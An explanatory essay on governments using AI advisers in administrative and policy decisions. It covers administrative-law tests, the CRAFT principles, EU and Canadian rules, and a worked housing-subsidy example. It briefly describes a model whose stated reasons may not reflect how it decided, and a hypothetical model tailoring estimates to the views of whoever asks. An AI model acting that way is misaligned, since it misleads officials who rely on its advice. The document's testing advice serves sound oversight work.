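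An agency may decide "major questions", those of great public significance, only if Congress has explicitly said that it wants the agency to do so. Caputo suggests that some choices about AI, such as the thresholds at which a risk counts as critical and the military use of autonomous AI, might likewise stay with people, or with AI under close human instruction.

Courts also check how an agency reached its decision. A judge may be unable to say whether a limit on soot is correct, but can check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its actual reasons rather than justifications it thought of later. Giving its actual reasons is the hardest requirement for a language model to meet, because its explanation may not describe what produced its answer. Caputo hopes that researchers will eventually be able to examine a model's internal workings, or the reasoning it writes out before answering,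 well enough to give a fuller guarantee that its stated reasons are the real ones than anyone has with human officials. Until they can, a minister should treat the model's explanation as an argument to check, not as a record of how it decided.

Finally, agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and respond to the public's comments. People affected by a rule often know things the agency doesn't, such as when a hospital's cleaners finish work. Caputo would require AI systems that make governance decisions to consider and respond to such comments.

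Caputo applies these tests to three tasks:

- Companies have to decide when an AI system needs a full risk evaluation. AI could do much of the research and propose a threshold under clear guidance, but an accountable person might still need to accept or reject it.
- Companies have limited staff to probe their systems for weaknesses. AI could decide where to send them, if it explained the allocation and a person approved any large shift.
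- Companies already ration computing power among users. If access becomes essential to modern life, users might need procedural rights like those of people who receive public benefits.

The first is closest to policy advice and gives the system a lot of technical work but no final say. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law often fits AI badly. One important mismatch is that an agency gets its power from a public law, whereas an official can give a chatbot influence over policy just by using it, so no court or legislature has an occasion to apply any of the tests.

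*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes rules for agencies that use AI. It describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which agencies need expertise to handle complicated problems, but the expertise makes their decisions harder for outsiders to follow, and the procedures meant to fix this slow government down. For example, changing one number in the American standard for fine-particle pollution took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. Federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

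Caputo would require each agency to keep a dossier on every AI system it uses in an administrative action, covering the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. If a model update in effect amended the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. Courts would base their deference on whether an agency had audited its systems to set standards, rather than on its expertise. The proposal would fill a gap in current law, which barely addresses a supplier replacing the model halfway through a programme. But an audit standard works well only where auditors can recognise a wrong answer, which they can't do on value questions.

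### The CRAFT principles

In July 2026, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha of Stellenbosch University in South Africa published five principles for using language models in everyday policy work. Their paper, *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, divides policymaking into collecting information, interpreting it, combining it and drafting.

Control means that policymakers decide what the model is for, and choose the model, data and infrastructure themselves instead of accepting a supplier's defaults. They must also remain able to do the work without the model. This last condition is hard to meet, because a ministry that cuts its analysts after buying an AI system may not be able to rehire them when the supplier changes its terms.

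Rigour means treating everything a model produces as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources, with specialist help where necessary. Fourie and colleagues compare a language model to a calculator that returns plausible answers instead of exact ones. The comparison understates what current models can do, but the advice to check their output doesn't depend on it.

Accountability means that a named person answers for each decision the model contributed to and cannot shift responsibility to the model. Fourie and colleagues rightly think this is possible only where control and rigour are already in place, since without them the named person is just somebody to blame.

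Fairness means identifying which people and ideas the model's training data under-represents and finding evidence about them elsewhere. Much of that data comes from a few countries and languages. A South African ministry that asked about rent subsidies might get a good summary of research on American cities and very little on backyard rooms in Soweto.

Transparency means that policymakers disclose where and how they used a model, with more detail when it contributed to the substance than when it only corrected grammar. Fourie and colleagues follow their own rule by disclosing that they used a model to help collect and synthesise sources, to criticise parts of the document and to draft its summary table.

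The principles would rule out much of what governments have done so far, including keeping ministers' prompts secret. But they carry no penalties and set no numerical standards, so a ministry could check three claims in a hundred and say it had been rigorous. The principles also don't specify which decisions are too important to delegate, apart from requiring that people stay in control.

### Binding rules in the European Union and Canada

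Binding rules are stricter, but they mostly protect individuals from automated decisions about their own cases. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is the best known. As adopted in 2016, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A government can therefore automate many decisions by passing such a law.

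Because the rule includes the word "solely", an agency might seem able to avoid it by having someone sign each result. The European Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. But the article still covers only decisions about particular people, so it does not apply when a minister uses a chatbot to decide how large a subsidy should be.

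The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

This rule does not yet apply to most of the uses that matter here. Article 14 was due to cover the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed this to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, cites late technical standards among the reasons for its changes. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according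 to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Annex III also covers systems that assess whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits. As adopted in 2024, it had no entry for advice to ministers on general policy. Even where Article 14 applies, it does not require anyone to show that the overseers catch errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems, and so does too little about the design and working conditions that cause people to rely too much on AI systems. For example, a caseworker who has four minutes per file can approve everything despite knowing about automation bias.

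Canada has a more detailed scheme. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments that use a system to make an administrative decision about a client, or to help an official make one. Before using the system, a department must complete and publish an assessment that assigns it one of four impact levels. The requirements in the table come from the 2023 version of the directive, which the government has since revised.

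| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may | Nobody in particular |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may | Nobody in particular |
| III | 51–75% | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | A person | The department's most senior official |
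| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Canada doesn't require a person to make the final decision at Levels I and II, so the boundary between Levels II and III is the most important, and a department can influence which level its system is assigned. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A system that scores 90 has 53% of the points and belongs at Level III. If the department also earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, such as consultation and checks on its data, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, which moves the system down to Level II.

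Rewarding precautions is reasonable, but the department answers the questions about its own system. Under the instructions, it should choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know an answer, so not knowing about a risk can lower the score. Publication helps because outsiders can at least see what the department claimed.

The directive covers advice as well as final decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives as covered examples a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers and a summary that helps them judge someone's eligibility. But the directive applies only to decisions about clients, so it doesn't cover systems that support policy decisions. For these, the guide only suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily.

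| Rule | Decisions about individuals | General policy and advice to ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, EU data protection | Covered if automated alone, with exceptions | Not covered |
| Article 14, EU AI Act | Covered for listed uses, from December 2027 | Not on the list |
| Canada's directive | Covered, even if an official decides | Voluntary |
| American rulemaking law | Other procedures apply | Covers agencies' rules, with or without AI, but not advice to the president |

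An AI recommendation to refuse one family a subsidy can thus carry more legal duties than AI advice on a rule that excludes 60,000 families. Governments have some reason for this, since a single family has little power, while a general policy faces scrutiny from parliament, the press and voters. But those checks work badly when nobody outside the ministry knows that AI shaped the policy or what officials asked it. A ministry that wanted to use AI advice responsibly would have to write most of its own rules.

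### A worked example: advice on a housing subsidy

Suppose a housing ministry has £120 million a year to help tenants with their rent. Officials are considering two plans, each of which would use the whole budget. The broad plan would pay £100 a month to 100,000 households, and the narrow plan would pay £250 a month to the 40,000 poorest. The ministry wants an AI adviser to help.

It could hand over three tasks fairly safely:

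- The system could summarise research on earlier subsidies, with a link to the source of each claim so that officials can check it.
- It could check calculations. If a draft claimed that the narrow plan could reach 50,000 households within the budget, the system should notice that this would cost £150 million.
- It could list objections. One is that landlords may raise rents once tenants have more money. If they captured 30% of the subsidy, tenants would gain £70 a month under the broad plan and £175 under the narrow one. Another is that a household earning £1 over the narrow plan's income limit would lose £3,000 a year.

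The ministry would find a missing objection harder to spot than a wrong sum, so it should also ask tenants and landlords what the list of objections leaves out. Public comment serves the same purpose in administrative law.

Before relying on an AI system's advice, the ministry should use its own past cases to measure the system's error rate. Officials could have the system write briefs on earlier housing decisions, using only what was known at the time, and check the claims against the files. They should choose cases that the ministry never published or that are more recent than the system's training data, because that data may include the outcomes of other cases.

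Officials have to check a large enough sample of claims. If a system gets 3% of its claims wrong, there is about a 5% chance that a check of 100 claims will find no errors (0.97^100). To be equally confident that the error rate is below 1%, officials would need to check about 300 claims and find no errors. At five minutes per claim, that would take 25 hours, which is very little for a programme of this size.

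Officials should then test whether the advice is stable. They could describe the money as "rent support", "a housing subsidy" and "payments to tenants that may reach landlords", reverse the order of the plans, and ask each version of the question several times. The estimate of how much landlords will capture should hardly change. If the recommended plan keeps changing, the ministry should ask the AI to compare the plans instead of recommending one.

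Officials should also submit the same request as users with opposed views, for example claiming to represent a tenants' union in one session and a landlords' association in another. Suppose the system estimates that landlords will capture 15% of the subsidy when the tenants' union asks and 45% when the landlords' association asks. The estimated gain to a tenant under the broad plan would then be £85 a month in the first session and £55 in the second. A ministry that finds such a gap should keep officials' opinions out of its prompts or use another system.

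The ministry should decide what counts as passing before it sees the results, and the supplier should not run the tests. Since human reviewers often miss errors, it should test them too. It also needs to record:

- the full prompts, including those whose answers officials discarded
- the model's version, its standing instructions and the sources it could read
- the test results
- who checked which claims, and what they changed
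- the name of the official who answers for the brief

The discarded answers would show if an official had reworded the question until the narrow plan won. The model's version matters because the test results apply only to the version tested. Under Canada's guide, upgrading a system's analytical capabilities is a reason for a new assessment, but retraining that does not significantly affect them is not. For policy advice, repeating a shorter set of tests after every change would be safer, since the ministry cannot know beforehand whether the effect will be significant.

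None of this determines which plan the ministry should choose. The broad plan helps 60,000 more households, while the narrow plan gives the poorest households two and a half times as much. The system can predict how many evictions each would prevent, but a minister or parliament has to decide whether preventing evictions matters more than easing the strain on a larger group. They may prefer to spend the money on building homes instead.

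An official who asks an AI system which plan is "most effective" can unknowingly let it choose the aim. The system has to pick a measure of effectiveness, and that measure may determine the answer. The minister should set the aims publicly, and officials should write them into the prompt. This is roughly what the "intelligible principle" test requires of Congress when it delegates power. If the minister hasn't settled on an aim, the system can show how well each plan would meet several possible aims.

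Once the subsidy exists, the ministry may want software to decide which families qualify. That would be a decision about individuals. In the EU, Article 22 would apply if no person were meaningfully involved, and Article 14 would apply from December 2027. In Canada, the department would have to complete and publish an impact assessment.

### Better justifications without better decisions

A ministry could follow this whole procedure after its minister had already chosen the narrow plan to please voters in a few marginal districts. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) raises a similar objection to Caputo's essay arguing that AI could improve how bureaucracies perceive, reason and decide. Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, thinks officials' incentives may limit government more than the quality of their information does. If the incentives stay the same, AI will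 help agencies write better justifications for the decisions they would have made anyway.

AI can make public comments on proposed rules less useful by making them easy to write. In a survey of 52 American government offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their final rules. Writing a detailed comment used to take expertise and money, so a good one was a sign that the sender had something at stake and something to say. AI removes that signal by letting anyone produce an expert-sounding comment. Agencies may respond by discounting all comments, which would give people with real knowledge less reason to write.

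New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million public comments on a 2017 change to American internet rules were fake. AI can now make such fakes harder to recognise.

Broughel also objects that Caputo assumes the reasoning an agency displays is the reasoning it used. This is a serious problem for every rule that relies on records. For example, the housing ministry's log of prompts shows what officials asked the system, but the marginal districts would never appear in it.

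Caputo replied in a note published with Broughel's essay. He agrees that without the right incentives, agencies might use AI for "scrutability theater" while carrying on much as before. But he thinks advanced AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly. He concedes that legal reforms are probably necessary and that nobody knows whether governments will use AI this way.

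The reply is convincing on errors and omissions. A tenants' group with a capable model could read the ministry's whole file in an afternoon, redo the sums and find the study that officials left out. The group also has a reason to look, which officials reviewing their own work often lack. But it can examine only what the ministry publishes, and if it uses the same model as the ministry, it may miss the same errors. An AI system might detect that the narrow plan favours marginal districts, but it could not establish that this was the minister's reason for choosing it.

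Broughel wants reforms that make agencies accountable for outcomes, and publishing forecasts is one way to do this. Before the subsidy starts, the ministry could publish its prediction that landlords will capture 30% of the money. It could also start the scheme a year earlier in some regions, chosen at random, so that everyone can compare rents there with rents elsewhere. If landlords capture 60%, the ministry will have to explain why its forecast was wrong, however well its original case was written.
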